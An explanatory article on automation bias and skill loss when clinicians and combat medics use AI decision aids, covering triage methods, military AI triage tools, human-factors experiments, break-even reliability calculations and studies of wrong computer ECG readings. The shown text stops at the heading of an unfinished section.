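# Automation bias and skill loss from clinical AI, and how combat medics can keep their triage skills

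## What does a combat medic decide in triage, and what would AI add?

Clinical decision-support software advises clinicians. It may mark a suspicious spot on a scan, print an interpretation of a heart trace, or estimate how likely an injured person is to be bleeding inside. Much of it now uses artificial intelligence (AI), which means developers train a model on past cases instead of writing every rule by hand. The advice is often useful, but clinicians sometimes follow it when it is wrong, and they may do worse without it once they are used to it. Most research on these two effects comes from hospitals, but armed forces are developing similar software for combat medics, who sort the wounded rarely and under stress and may lose the software when casualties are heaviest.

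A combat medic is a soldier who gives emergency care close to the point of injury, usually before a doctor sees the casualty. The US Army's code for the job is 68W, and the U.S. Army Reserve gives its official name as combat medical specialist. *Health Care Specialist (68W)*, an Army job description archived in 2012, lists ten weeks of basic training and sixteen of medical training. Recruits must also certify as emergency medical technicians, the grade of many American ambulance crews, according to the U.S. Army's *Army combat medics serve as a force multiplier*. The job description includes outpatient care, blood samples and the preparation of operating rooms alongside battlefield treatment, so a medic can work for months without triaging a group of casualties.

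### The categories

Triage means sorting casualties by urgency and chance of survival when responders cannot treat everyone at once. This happens in a mass-casualty event, when there are more casualties than the available people and supplies can treat. Military medics have traditionally learned four categories. Immediate casualties will die soon unless someone stops the bleeding, opens the airway or gets them to surgery. Delayed casualties need hospital treatment but can wait for it. Minimal casualties have small wounds and can help themselves or each other, and most can walk. Expectant casualties will probably die whatever the medic does with the available supplies. They get pain relief and company while the medic treats people who can be saved.

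The same wound can fall into different triage categories depending on the care available and the number of other casualties. A soldier bleeding into the abdomen is immediate if a surgical team is twenty minutes away, but may be expectant if there is no surgeon, no blood and a dozen others waiting. Over-triage means rating a casualty as more urgent than the injuries warrant, which uses up a place on the helicopter. Under-triage means rating a casualty as less urgent than the injuries warrant, and that person may die waiting.

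### One casualty, two methods

START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) and SALT (Sort, Assess, Life-saving interventions, Treatment and/or Transport) are stepwise methods that first responders learn. Suppose a soldier with a blast wound to the thigh is lying by a road, bleeding heavily. He takes 24 breaths a minute, has no pulse at the wrist, and squeezes the medic's hand when told to.

With START, the medic first tells everyone who can walk to move to a chosen spot, and rates them as minor. The soldier stays where he is, so the medic checks his breathing. If he were not breathing, the medic would open his airway, then rate him as immediate if breathing resumed and as dead if it did not. He is taking 24 breaths a minute. If he were taking more than 30, the medic would rate him as immediate without further checks. Because he is under that limit, the medic checks his wrist pulse. He has none,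 so the medic rates him as immediate, controls the bleeding and moves on. If he had a pulse, the medic would check whether he could follow a simple command, and rate him as delayed if he could and immediate if he could not.

SALT starts with a rougher sort. The medic tells those who can walk to move away, and will assess them last. The medic then asks the rest to wave. Those who wave or move with purpose are assessed second, and those who lie still or have an obvious threat to life are assessed first. The soldier's bleeding puts him among those assessed first. Before giving him a category, the medic does the few things that save lives quickly, in his case applying a tourniquet. The medic then checks whether he obeys commands, has a wrist pulse, breathes without distress, and has his major bleeding under control. If he passed all four checks, he would be delayed, or minimal if his injuries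 were minor. He fails on the pulse, so the medic must judge whether he is likely to survive with the resources at hand. He is immediate if so, and expectant if not.

SALT, unlike START, requires the medic to judge whether a soldier should get rescue or comfort care. That judgment depends on how much blood is in the cooler, when the next vehicle comes, and how many others are waiting, none of which the medic can learn by examining the soldier.

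### What medics do in real events

Medics seldom follow either method exactly. *Limitations of Triage in Military Mass Casualty Response* (Rush, Lauria and colleagues, 2024) surveyed special operations medics about 29 real mass-casualty events from 1996 to 2022, with 1,075 casualties in all. The median event had three medics and 15 casualties; the largest had 519 casualties. The medics did not use a formal algorithm or coloured markers in any of the events, and they used four or more formal categories in only one. They carried out life-saving interventions in 27. One lesson the paper draws is that "intuitive triage categories are the default", meaning that medics look at the casualties, decide who is dying now, and act on that judgement.

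The evidence is limited because the researchers approached medics through their own network, they had expected the result, and only one of the events came from a 68W. A young medic on a first deployment may rely on a memorised sequence more than an Air Force pararescueman does, but this sample can't show whether that is true. The result does fit earlier reviews of mass-casualty events that the paper cites, in which medics used formal triage systems 16 per cent of the time and, when they did, sorted casualties with only 36 to 52 per cent accuracy.

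The doctrine changed to match a year later. Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC) is the US military's set of guidelines for treating casualties under fire and before they reach hospital. Until 2025 it gave responders almost no guidance on how to assign triage categories. *Triage in Action* (2025), a review in support of the committee that writes the guidelines, reported that responders did not use formal triage tools in 93 per cent of the events it covered. It also set out a replacement, which the committee endorsed and added to the guidelines.

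The new method has two passes. On the first, the medic separates urgent casualties, who are dying now, from everyone else, and treats immediate threats to life along the way in MARCH order: massive haemorrhage, airway, respiration, circulation, then hypothermia and head injury. On the second, slower pass, the medic sorts casualties into urgent, priority and routine. The military already uses these words for evacuation, so a commander with no medical training knows what each one means for vehicles and stretchers. The soldier with the thigh wound is urgent on the first pass and gets a tourniquet. If that stabilises him, he may drop to priority on the second. If he still needs blood and a surgeon, he stays urgent as long as both are within reach. If they aren't, he could become routine, a category that now includes both the lightly wounded and those the medic expects to die.

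These steps don't follow a fixed algorithm. The argument for the method is that no algorithm has proved itself in real combat events, so an experienced person's clinical judgment should lead. This makes skill more important, because a medic can look up a forgotten flowchart on a card, but judgment comes from practice. Software that makes these judgments for medics could take away that practice.

### What the software would do

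The argument for giving medics software starts with the expected number of casualties. In *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems in Resource-Limited Environments to Save Lives*, Umlauf, Remley and colleagues (2025) expect a war between major powers to bring casualty rates not seen since the Second World War, disrupt evacuation and force medics to make hard triage decisions repeatedly. They suggest that AI advice could fill gaps in expertise and might spare medics some moral injury, the lasting harm of having had to make such choices. The paper calls for research and reports no trial results. In *The Future of Combat Medicine*, Quinn, Elenberg and Elster (2026) picked the innovations they think will matter most. Quinn, who has volunteered as a medic in Ukraine, included AI support for triage and evacuation, which he expects to help "even non-clinical responders" decide whom to treat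 next.

As of December 2026, public records show that one AI triage aid for medics has regulatory clearance and several are in trials, but none is clearly standard issue.

The simplest aids are scores that a medic can calculate from vital signs, by hand or with a device. The shock index is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two blood pressure numbers). A healthy adult at rest scores about 0.5 to 0.7. If the soldier by the road has a pulse of 130 and a systolic pressure of 80, he scores about 1.6, which points to serious blood loss. Such scores don't need AI or clearance as a new invention, but they use vital signs from a single moment and don't take the wound into account.

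APPRAISE-HRI, an Android app from the US Army's medical research command, goes further by rating a casualty's bleeding risk as I (low), II (average) or III (high). It bases the rating on patterns over time in heart rate and blood pressure readings from a monitor, and produces it within ten minutes, according to HJF, a foundation that helped to build the app. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, cleared it in 2024, and the US Army's *FDA clears first AI software for hemorrhage triage of combat casualties* describes it as the first triage system cleared for assessing haemorrhage risk. The app's FDA summary, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, allows military healthcare providers to screen for haemorrhage with it but rules out using it to diagnose or to direct treatment.

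MRDC's *APPRAISE Lands Publication in New England's Top Medical Journal* (2025) reports that the developers trained the app on 1,700 cases and that an independent statistician checked it on nearly 6,000 more, from American emergency departments and medical transport. Of those 5,895 patients, 543 had haemorrhagic injuries. Bleeding patients were 6.88 times as likely as the others to be placed at level III, and 0.18 times as likely to be placed at level I. The chance that a patient at a given level is bleeding also depends on how common bleeding is among the casualties. In the study about 9 per cent were bleeding, which gives a patient at level III a 41 per cent chance of bleeding and a patient at level I a chance of about 2 per cent. If a blast left half the casualties bleeding and the same ratios held, those chances would rise to 87 per cent and 15 per cent. A medic who treated "low risk"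 as "not bleeding" would then be wrong about roughly one in seven of the casualties at level I.

Time also limits the app. If 15 casualties share one monitor, at up to ten minutes each, a full round could take two and a half hours. In the events that Rush and colleagues collected, medics spent a median of an hour and a half on scene. The app therefore suits the second pass better than the first. In December 2025, MRDC described training material for medics and wrote that broader adoption was still to come. GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Decision Support System Aims to Improve Battlefield Triage*, an interview with the lead developer, explains what the app can do but reports no unit that carries it.

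Other systems being tested are meant to pick out or rank casualties across a whole scene. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wants drones and ground robots to carry sensors over a mass-casualty scene while algorithms identify the people who need urgent hands-on care. It held the final of its prize competition for such systems, the DARPA Triage Challenge, in November 2026. DARPA based half of the score on how well the machines located casualties and classified them quickly and accurately, and a fifth on the share of severely injured casualties whom medics treated in time. Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, reported that a University of Maryland team won with custom drones and three four-legged robots. The scene was a simulated tornado strike on an open-air market with 54 casualties, some of them in cellars and cars. In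 a separate contest in 2025, teams wrote algorithms for DARPA that predict from physiological signals who will need a life-saving intervention. Lagazzi, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of the Field AI Triage Algorithm in Special Operations Surgical Teams*, tested another triage algorithm with military surgical teams, and British and American researchers have tried AI triage with medics.

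Chat advisers are closer to the front line. *AI戰場醫療新突破* (葉, 2026) describes two. ALICE, which the Ukrainian trauma surgeon Roman Kuziv developed on Google's Gemini, gives TCCC guidance after a user photographs a wound and answers questions. It has one mode for medics and another for everyone else, and Ukrainian medics are testing it in the field. FieldCare GPT, from the University of Pittsburgh, is experimental. It runs entirely offline so that the enemy cannot detect a signal, draws on military medical handbooks, and links each answer to its source. Both tools mainly advise on how to treat one casualty rather than how to rank many.

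Two other products could bring AI advice into a medic's kit. One is a portable smart ultrasound for triage points, which the Marine Corps is buying on a faster schedule, as *Marine Corps fast-tracks AI-powered ultrasounds, blood coolers to battlefield* (Seck, 2026) reported in October. The other is BATDOK-J, a handheld device on which medics record injuries and treatments. Soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division tried it for 21 days in 2025 (McGovern, 2025, *Inside BATDOK-J's Soldier touchpoint*). They used it again in a large exercise in early 2026, when their entries fed a dashboard for commanders (Deegan, 2026, *CECOM ASIC advances MEDLOG visibility with BATDOK-J integration*). BATDOK-J gives no triage advice, but BAE Systems (2025) has a contract to develop the underlying software further, and the planned additions include AI decision support. Medics would then get advice on the same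 screen where they already type their findings.

### Errors with the software on, and errors with it off

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's advice over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. If the app shows level I for a casualty who is pale and confused and has a rigid belly, a medic who trusts the screen and moves on makes a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the app raises no alarm about a quiet casualty and the medic never goes over to look.

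Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work. A sergeant who could once spot internal bleeding from skin colour, pulse and behaviour spends three years reading risk levels off a phone. When the battery dies, the sergeant hesitates over casualties they could once have assessed in seconds. A recruit who has had the app since the first week of training would hesitate too, but because they never learned to read those signs, they have no skill to refresh. Some authors call this never-skilling, and *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) calls it "upskilling inhibition". That systematic review found 22 papers on deskilling from medical AI, all of them interview studies, reviews, essays or opinion pieces. The papers disagreed on whether over-reliance leads to deskilling or deskilling leads to over-reliance.

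Automation bias causes harm while the software is in use. Deskilling and failure to acquire a skill show up in unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task without the software. A medic can have one problem without the other, since an excellent diagnostician may still defer to the software when it is wrong, and a medic who catches all its false readings may have become slow and unsure without it.

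Researchers need different tests for automation bias and deskilling. To measure automation bias, they show people wrong advice and count how often those people give a wrong answer when they would have been right alone. How often this happens in the field depends on aid reliability, the share of cases in which the software's advice is correct. To measure deskilling, researchers need a baseline from before the software arrived. Suppose a medic sorts 80 per cent of casualties correctly before using an app, 90 per cent with it, and 80 per cent when it fails. The medic has lost the app's help but no skill. If the last figure is 70 per cent, the medic may have lost skill as well, provided the cases were equally hard and ordinary forgetting does not explain the drop. Recruits who trained with the app from the start have no earlier figure, so the fair comparison is with recruits who trained without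 it.

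## Why do people follow wrong advice from a machine?

People sometimes follow wrong advice from a machine even when they have a correct instrument in front of them and know it is correct. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment with 80 students at a flight simulator. They used a joystick to track a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Skitka told them that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was not.

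Out of 100 events, the aid did not flag six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still handled more events correctly overall, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68 for students without the aid, because the aid was usually right.

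The same bias appears in medicine. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies from health care and other fields, and its pooled estimate was that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. But the medical evidence was thin. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) found 40 usable studies, only six of them in health care, and few of the 40 statistically tested the bias against a control condition. Most of the theory therefore comes from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, mainly in aviation and process control.

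Some of the effect may have little to do with machines. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice but credited it to an AI system in some cases and to a human expert in others. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* summarises three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert, and civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm. Skitka concluded that automation bias is unique to automated settings, but the simulator study compared the aid only with no aid, not with a colleague calling out the same events.

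### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay too close to the first answer they see. A medic who reads "low risk" before examining a casualty may adjust that estimate too little when the pulse and skin show signs of higher risk. Anchoring would explain why it makes little difference whether the advice comes from a person or a machine.

Direct evidence for anchoring is weak. In three further studies with 200 students in all, Skitka described a conflict between a computer and a set of gauges, stated how often each was right, and asked which the students would follow. In the aircraft version, the computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, and the gauges then showed that engine 2 was failing. Strong anchoring on the first answer should have made students favour the computer, but their average was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow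 the computer). Anchoring may still matter in clinical judgment, because a pale, confused casualty leaves more room for it than two plain statements do. A better test would vary whether people see the advice before or after they judge for themselves, which is the idea behind commit-first interfaces.

### Reduced search for evidence

Another explanation, which Skitka inferred from the same studies, is that people who make commission errors mostly fail to look at the other evidence, rather than seeing it and discounting it. When the students had both readings in front of them, they generally chose the more reliable source. In the simulator, where they had to look at the gauges themselves, they often followed the aid.

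Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi directly measured how much people checked that prescriptions were safe. People with decision support checked less, and those who checked less made more errors when the software was wrong. Careful people may both check more and make fewer errors, so the second finding doesn't prove that the missing checks caused the errors.

Reduced search can't explain every case either. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which people opened all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". A medic might feel a weak pulse and register it as normal because the screen shows level I.

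The content of the advice may also matter. When one source in Skitka's scenarios recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing, students leaned towards acting, whichever source recommended it. In triage, that would make a false alarm more persuasive than false reassurance. However, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that clinicians stop looking most readily when a machine advises that a case is normal. Both could be true, since a clinician who responds to a false alarm goes to the patient and may discover the mistake, but is less likely to do so after a false all-clear because they go elsewhere.

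### The effort of checking

How much people check a machine's advice depends partly on how much work checking takes. Sánchez contrasts software that marks a spot on an image, which a doctor can check by looking at the spot, with software that proposes a diagnosis, which takes much the same reasoning to check as to make unaided. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias mainly where advice was hard to verify, typically in diagnosis. A bleeding-risk rating from APPRAISE-HRI, the Army's triage app, is also hard to verify, because the medic can only check it by examining the casualty, which is the work the app is meant to reduce.

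The one experiment that varied complexity in prescribing found that wrong advice misled students about equally in simple and complex tasks. Lyell and colleagues gave 120 senior medical students nine prescribing tasks, each with one dangerous drug order among safe ones. The simple tasks had three drugs and the complex ones had eight. The complex tasks may not have been much harder, though, since students working without alerts missed 46 per cent of the dangerous orders in the simple tasks and 48 per cent in the complex ones.

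Telling people to check does not seem to be enough. The medical students had a drug reference on the same screen and instructions to consult it. In another simulator experiment, with 144 students, Skitka told some that they must verify every instruction, and added the word "Verify" to the aid's messages for half of them. Neither step reduced errors. Explaining the bias to students reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors.

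People may also not notice that they have skipped anything. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and reported less effort, even when they had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

### Divided attention

Automation complacency means monitoring a machine too little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and proposed a single attention-based model of both. It found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Skitka's students had to keep the joystick moving, so it made sense for them to give less attention to the gauges, which the aid was also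 monitoring.

Lyell and Coiera found the bias in people doing a single task, so it doesn't require a heavy workload. Interruptions made no difference in the prescribing experiment, perhaps because the half-finished order stayed on the screen and showed students where they had left off. A medic kneeling on a wound and listening to a radio has no such reminder. A second person may not help much if that person is busy too. In Skitka's experiment, 48 pairs made as many errors as 48 students working alone, but the second member of each pair also had multiplication problems to do.

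### Trust, and why reliable aids hide their errors

A run of correct advice gives people good reason to trust the next piece. In Skitka's first experiment, students made more errors of both kinds if they believed the aid made them more accurate or felt that it took over responsibility for the gauges. Yet the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. They already relied on it too much, and telling them its true error rate might have made them rely on it more.

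People are less likely to catch each error when an app is more reliable, because checking is less rewarding. Suppose a medic needs 30 seconds to check a reading. If the app is wrong once in five readings, finding an error takes two and a half minutes of checking on average. If it is wrong once in a hundred, finding one takes 50 minutes, so most people would check less. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which highly accurate automation increased automation bias, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors from a generally reliable system when they have several tasks and are at the end of a shift.

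The more reliable aid may still be safer overall. If an app is right 80 per cent of the time and the medic catches 60 per cent of its errors, eight wrong readings in every hundred get through. If it is right 99 per cent of the time and the medic catches only 20 per cent of its errors, fewer than one gets through. This comparison assumes that errors are scattered at random. A model used on casualties unlike those in its training data may give wrong readings with high confidence for most of them, and a medic who has stopped checking would miss a whole group of errors on the same day.

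### Rejecting good advice

People also reject advice that is right. A medic who dismisses a correct level III rating because the casualty is talking and joking under-triages that casualty, as does a medic who accepts a false level I rating.

In the prescribing experiment, students overrode correct alerts and prescribed the dangerous drug in 8.3 per cent of scenarios. They often said that the patient already took the drug, or that the patient's condition called for it. Rejecting correct advice may also explain part of a result that Sánchez reports from a trial with 50 physicians. Physicians with access to GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, scored 76 per cent on difficult diagnostic cases, against 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers suggested that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or written poor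 prompts, but tested neither explanation. If physicians did dismiss correct suggestions for that reason, they had anchored on their own answer.

False alarms give people another reason to reject advice. Sánchez describes a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose alerts were correct only 12 per cent of the time. A clinician who ignored every alert would be right 88 per cent of the time but would lose the benefit of the correct ones. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, note that false alarms and missed cases have unequal effects on people's tendency to act when the aid raises an alarm and to hold back when it is silent. A single trust score can hide this difference.

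The medic will sometimes be right to overrule the app, because only the medic can see the wound. Good use of an aid means rejecting wrong advice more often than right advice. Training that makes medics suspicious of all advice could reduce commission errors but increase under-triage.

### How researchers measure the bias

The basic measure is people's accuracy with correct advice, with wrong advice and with none. In the prescribing experiment, students missed 49.1 per cent of dangerous orders with no alerts, 8.3 per cent when the alerts were correct and 77.8 per cent when they were wrong. Compared with no alerts, correct alerts prevented about 41 misses per hundred dangerous orders, and wrong alerts added about 29.

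A second measure is how often people switch answers, which researchers find by recording a person's answer before and after showing the advice. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* reports a study in which clinicians abandoned a correct decision for a computer's wrong one in 6 per cent of cases. Anchoring on the computer's answer can't easily explain those cases, because the clinicians had already reached their own. Researchers also need to count switches from wrong to right, since an aid that causes six bad switches and twenty good ones does more good than harm. Asking for an answer first may change how people treat the advice, so the result may not apply to software that shows its advice at once.

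Sánchez describes a trial that gave 44 physicians either ordinary suggestions from a language model or suggestions with serious errors planted in half of the cases. The planted errors made the physicians' reasoning less accurate, although all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Because no group worked without AI, the trial can't show whether either group did worse than it would have done unaided.

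Suppose, for example, that medics classify 70 per cent of casualties correctly unaided, 85 per cent when an app's advice is right and 40 per cent when it is wrong. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by only 30 points, and the other 15 points of the 45-point gap come from the help they get when the advice is right.

### When an aid does more good than harm

The overall effect depends on aid reliability, written here as r:

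aided accuracy = r × (accuracy when advice is right) + (1 − r) × (accuracy when advice is wrong)

In the invented example, an app that is right 90 per cent of the time gives 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 40, or 80.5 per cent, which beats the unaided 70. At 60 per cent reliability the result is 67 per cent, and the medics would do better without it. The break-even point is where the aided and unaided figures are equal:

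break-even r = (unaided accuracy − accuracy when advice is wrong) ÷ (accuracy when advice is right − accuracy when advice is wrong)

This gives 30 ÷ 45, so the app helps only if it is right more than about 67 per cent of the time. If the medics rejected good advice less often and scored 95 per cent when the app was right, the break-even point would drop to about 55 per cent. It would also drop if they caught more of the bad advice.

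The same calculation works on real results.

| Task | Advice right | Advice wrong | No advice | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented triage example | 85% | 40% | 70% | 67% |
| Simulated flight (Skitka) | 94% | 47% | 84% | 77% |
| Catching a dangerous drug order (Lyell and colleagues) | 92% | 22% | 51% | 41% |
| Prescribing a safe drug (Lyell and colleagues) | 95% | 36% | 93% | 96% |

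An aid is most likely to help where people do badly alone. The last two rows come from the same students using the same software. Unaided, they missed half of the dangerous orders, so even a mediocre alert would help. They rarely withheld a safe drug unless a false alert prompted them to, so alerts could hardly improve those decisions and could make them much worse.

The formula uses the same unaided accuracy whether the aid is right or wrong, but the two may differ. Skitka's students working without the aid handled nearly all of the 12 events on which the aid failed, but only 82 per cent of the other 88. Allowing for this difference raises the break-even point from 77 to about 80 per cent, still below the aid's reliability of 88 per cent. The formula also counts every mistake equally, although leaving a bleeding soldier to wait is usually worse than moving a stable one too soon.

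Experiments also use far more wrong advice than most working systems produce, because researchers need enough errors to study. In the prescribing experiment, half of the aided tasks came with wrong alerts. To estimate the effect in the field, researchers must use the field value of r in the formula. Even then, the other figures in the formula may differ in the field, because people who see fewer errors will probably catch a smaller share of them.

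## How often do wrong computer readings of ECGs mislead clinicians?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Most hospital machines print a suggested diagnosis on the same sheet as the trace. According to *The Role of an ECG Interpretation Algorithm*, a page by GE Healthcare, which makes this software, work on it began in the 1950s, and computers read more than 100 million ECGs a year in the United States. Clinicians have therefore worked with computer readings of ECGs for longer than with any other kind of automated advice.

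In the main experiment and two studies of patient records, clinicians left wrong computer readings uncorrected between about a quarter and two-fifths of the time. An ECG reading is easier to check than a bleeding-risk rating from APPRAISE-HRI, because the tracing is on the same sheet as the computer's reading.

### Thirty doctors and 100 tracings

*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 30 fellows (doctors training in a specialty) at a hospital in Brno, Czech Republic. Fifteen were training in cardiology and 15 in other fields, such as oncology and gastroenterology. Each fellow read the same 100 ECGs three times, with four weeks between rounds, which gave 9,000 readings. Three experienced cardiologists had agreed on the right diagnosis for each ECG.

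In one round, the fellows got no suggestions and wrote their own diagnosis. In another, each tracing came with one suggested diagnosis, and the fellows either confirmed it or wrote a different one. The suggestion was deliberately wrong for half of the tracings. In the last round, each tracing came with four suggestions, one of them right, and the fellows picked one. They had no time limit, no patient history and no feedback until the study ended.

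*Automation Bias and Interpreter Uncertainty when Reading 12-lead Electrocardiograms*, a 2018 conference talk on the same data, reports readers' accuracy with single suggestions. When the suggestion was right, cardiology fellows read 84.9 per cent of tracings correctly and the others 86.4 per cent. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 41.7 and 27.4 per cent. The cardiology fellows therefore lost their advantage when the suggestion was right, while wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most among the doctors who knew least about ECGs.

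Those falls of 43 and 59 points include the gain from correct suggestions, so measuring the harm from wrong ones requires the fellows' unaided accuracy. Novotny and colleagues plot unaided accuracy on a graph, and it can be estimated from their odds ratios. The odds of a correct reading (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.40 times as high with no suggestion as with a wrong one. Accuracy with a wrong suggestion averaged 34.5 per cent across both groups, so unaided accuracy was about 42 per cent. Wrong suggestions therefore lowered the fellows' accuracy by about 8 points, and correct ones raised it by about 43.

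The fellows found these tracings so hard that they did better with suggestions than without, even though half the suggestions were wrong. By the break-even formula, which weights all mistakes equally, suggestions would do more good than harm if they were right more than about 15 per cent of the time.

The fellows also recorded whether they agreed with each suggestion. Cardiology fellows accepted 30.7 per cent of the wrong ones and the others accepted 42.3 per cent, though with only 15 fellows in each group, the difference could be chance. Cardiology fellows rejected about 69 per cent of the wrong suggestions but gave the correct diagnosis on only 42 per cent of those tracings. Similarly, a medic who distrusts a false "low risk" rating still has to work out what is wrong with the casualty.

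### Confidence

The fellows rated their confidence in each reading from 1 to 10. Among correct readings, a single suggestion raised average confidence from 7.95 to 8.17 for cardiology fellows and from 6.96 to 7.36 for the other fellows. Fellows were less confident when the suggestion was wrong, even if they overruled it and got the diagnosis right. Some apparently sensed that the suggestion didn't match the trace.

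Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match, and it was weaker for cardiology fellows when the computer's suggestion was wrong. The 2018 talk describes a model that used confidence to predict whether a reading was correct. It was right 62.8 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Cardiology fellows were also more confident than other participants when they made dangerous mistakes. A rule such as "ask for help when you feel unsure" would therefore miss many errors.

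### One suggestion or four

With four suggestions, the odds of a correct reading were 4.43 times as high as with a single wrong one. That implies an accuracy of about 70 per cent, compared with an average of 60 per cent in the round with single suggestions. Novotny and colleagues think a list weakens anchoring because it makes doctors compare the options instead of confirming or rejecting the first one they see. They recommend that manufacturers consider printing several diagnoses.

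Practice is the first of two other explanations. Half of the fellows began without suggestions and half began with single ones, so practice can't explain the difference between those two rounds. But everyone did the four-suggestion round last, after seeing every tracing twice and working for about two more months in a hospital where they regularly read ECGs. The lack of feedback and the gaps between rounds would have limited the effect of practice but not removed it.

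Second, the right answer was always on the list, so the fellows only had to recognise it, and guessing would have scored 25 per cent. The single suggestion was right only half the time. On the same figures, a single suggestion that was right 70 per cent of the time would have led to about the same accuracy as the list of four. A fair test would use one program, show some doctors its top answer and others its top four, and include cases where all four are wrong.

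### A written diagnosis or marked segments

Software can also point to the evidence without naming a disease. In *Tell Me or Show Me?*, Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) gave 23 physicians in Würzburg, Germany, nine ECGs to diagnose. Three were plain, three had the relevant segments marked in colour, and three came with a written diagnosis. Accuracy was 56 per cent with the plain tracings, 66 per cent with the marked ones and 80 per cent with the written diagnosis. Only the difference between the plain tracings and those with a written diagnosis was statistically significant.

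An eye tracker recorded where the physicians looked. They spent 31 per cent of their viewing time on the relevant segments of the plain tracings and 50 per cent when those segments were marked. With a written diagnosis they spent 32 per cent, hardly more than with no help, yet they were far more accurate. They may have understood the segments better once they had a name for the problem, or they may have simply accepted the software's diagnosis. In the second case a wrong diagnosis would have misled them, but all the advice in the study was correct, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

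Fourteen of the 23 physicians preferred the written diagnosis. Many found the marks distracting and hard to ignore, and felt less free to read the ECG in their usual order. The physicians still got about a fifth of the answers wrong when they were shown the correct written diagnosis. The researchers had told them that the algorithm was very good but not perfect, and some may have rejected the diagnosis because they couldn't find evidence for it on the trace. Showing the marks and the written diagnosis together might help, but the study did not test this.

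### From a wrong reading to a wrong treatment

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti produced the first controlled evidence in 2003. They had 30 residents (doctors in hospital training) read 23 ECGs with and without the computer's diagnosis, and the computer's wrong diagnoses significantly influenced the residents' answers.

A wrong computer reading can also change the treatment doctors recommend without changing how they interpret the ECG. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 residents a short case and one ECG. Some copies carried a false computer reading of acute ischaemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle). The false reading did not significantly change how residents interpreted the ECG, but 30 per cent of those who received it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10 per cent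 of those who did not. Among residents who diagnosed ischaemia themselves, the figures were 54 and 25 per cent. Residents seem to have treated the computer reading as a second opinion, which made them readier to act. The study used only one ECG, but its results suggest that research measuring only diagnoses underestimates the harm.

In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) rechecked 2,298 ECGs from patient records that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can cause strokes. The label was wrong on 442 (19 per cent). For 92 patients, the physician who ordered the ECG did not correct the mistake. Thirty-nine patients received treatment they did not need, including drugs to control the rhythm and anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. Ninety had unnecessary tests, and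 43 received a false final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation.

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (2019) reported a similar check in Swedish primary care that also covered atrial flutter, a rhythm related to atrial fibrillation.

| | Bogun and colleagues | Swedish primary care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whom the computer labelled | 1,085 | 988 |
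| Patients with a false label | 382 (35%) | 89 (9%) |
| False labels that physicians left uncorrected | 92 (24% of false labels) | 36 (40% of false labels) |
| Patients who received wrong treatment | 39 | 12 (anticoagulants only) |

The Swedish software was wrong for far fewer patients than the software in the older study, and the Swedish doctors corrected a smaller share of its mistakes. That would be expected with a more reliable aid, although the studies also differed in their doctors, patients and decades. Even so, fewer false labels were left in place in Sweden, about 36 for every 1,000 patients with a computer label, compared with 85 in the older study.

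Neither study had a group of doctors working without the software, so some of these patients might have received the same wrong diagnosis anyway. Later writers have also exaggerated the older result. Bittencourt (2025), in *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?*, an editorial on automation bias, states that physicians failed to correct more than two-thirds of the false readings, but Bogun and colleagues reported this in 24 per cent of patients.

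### How often current readings are wrong

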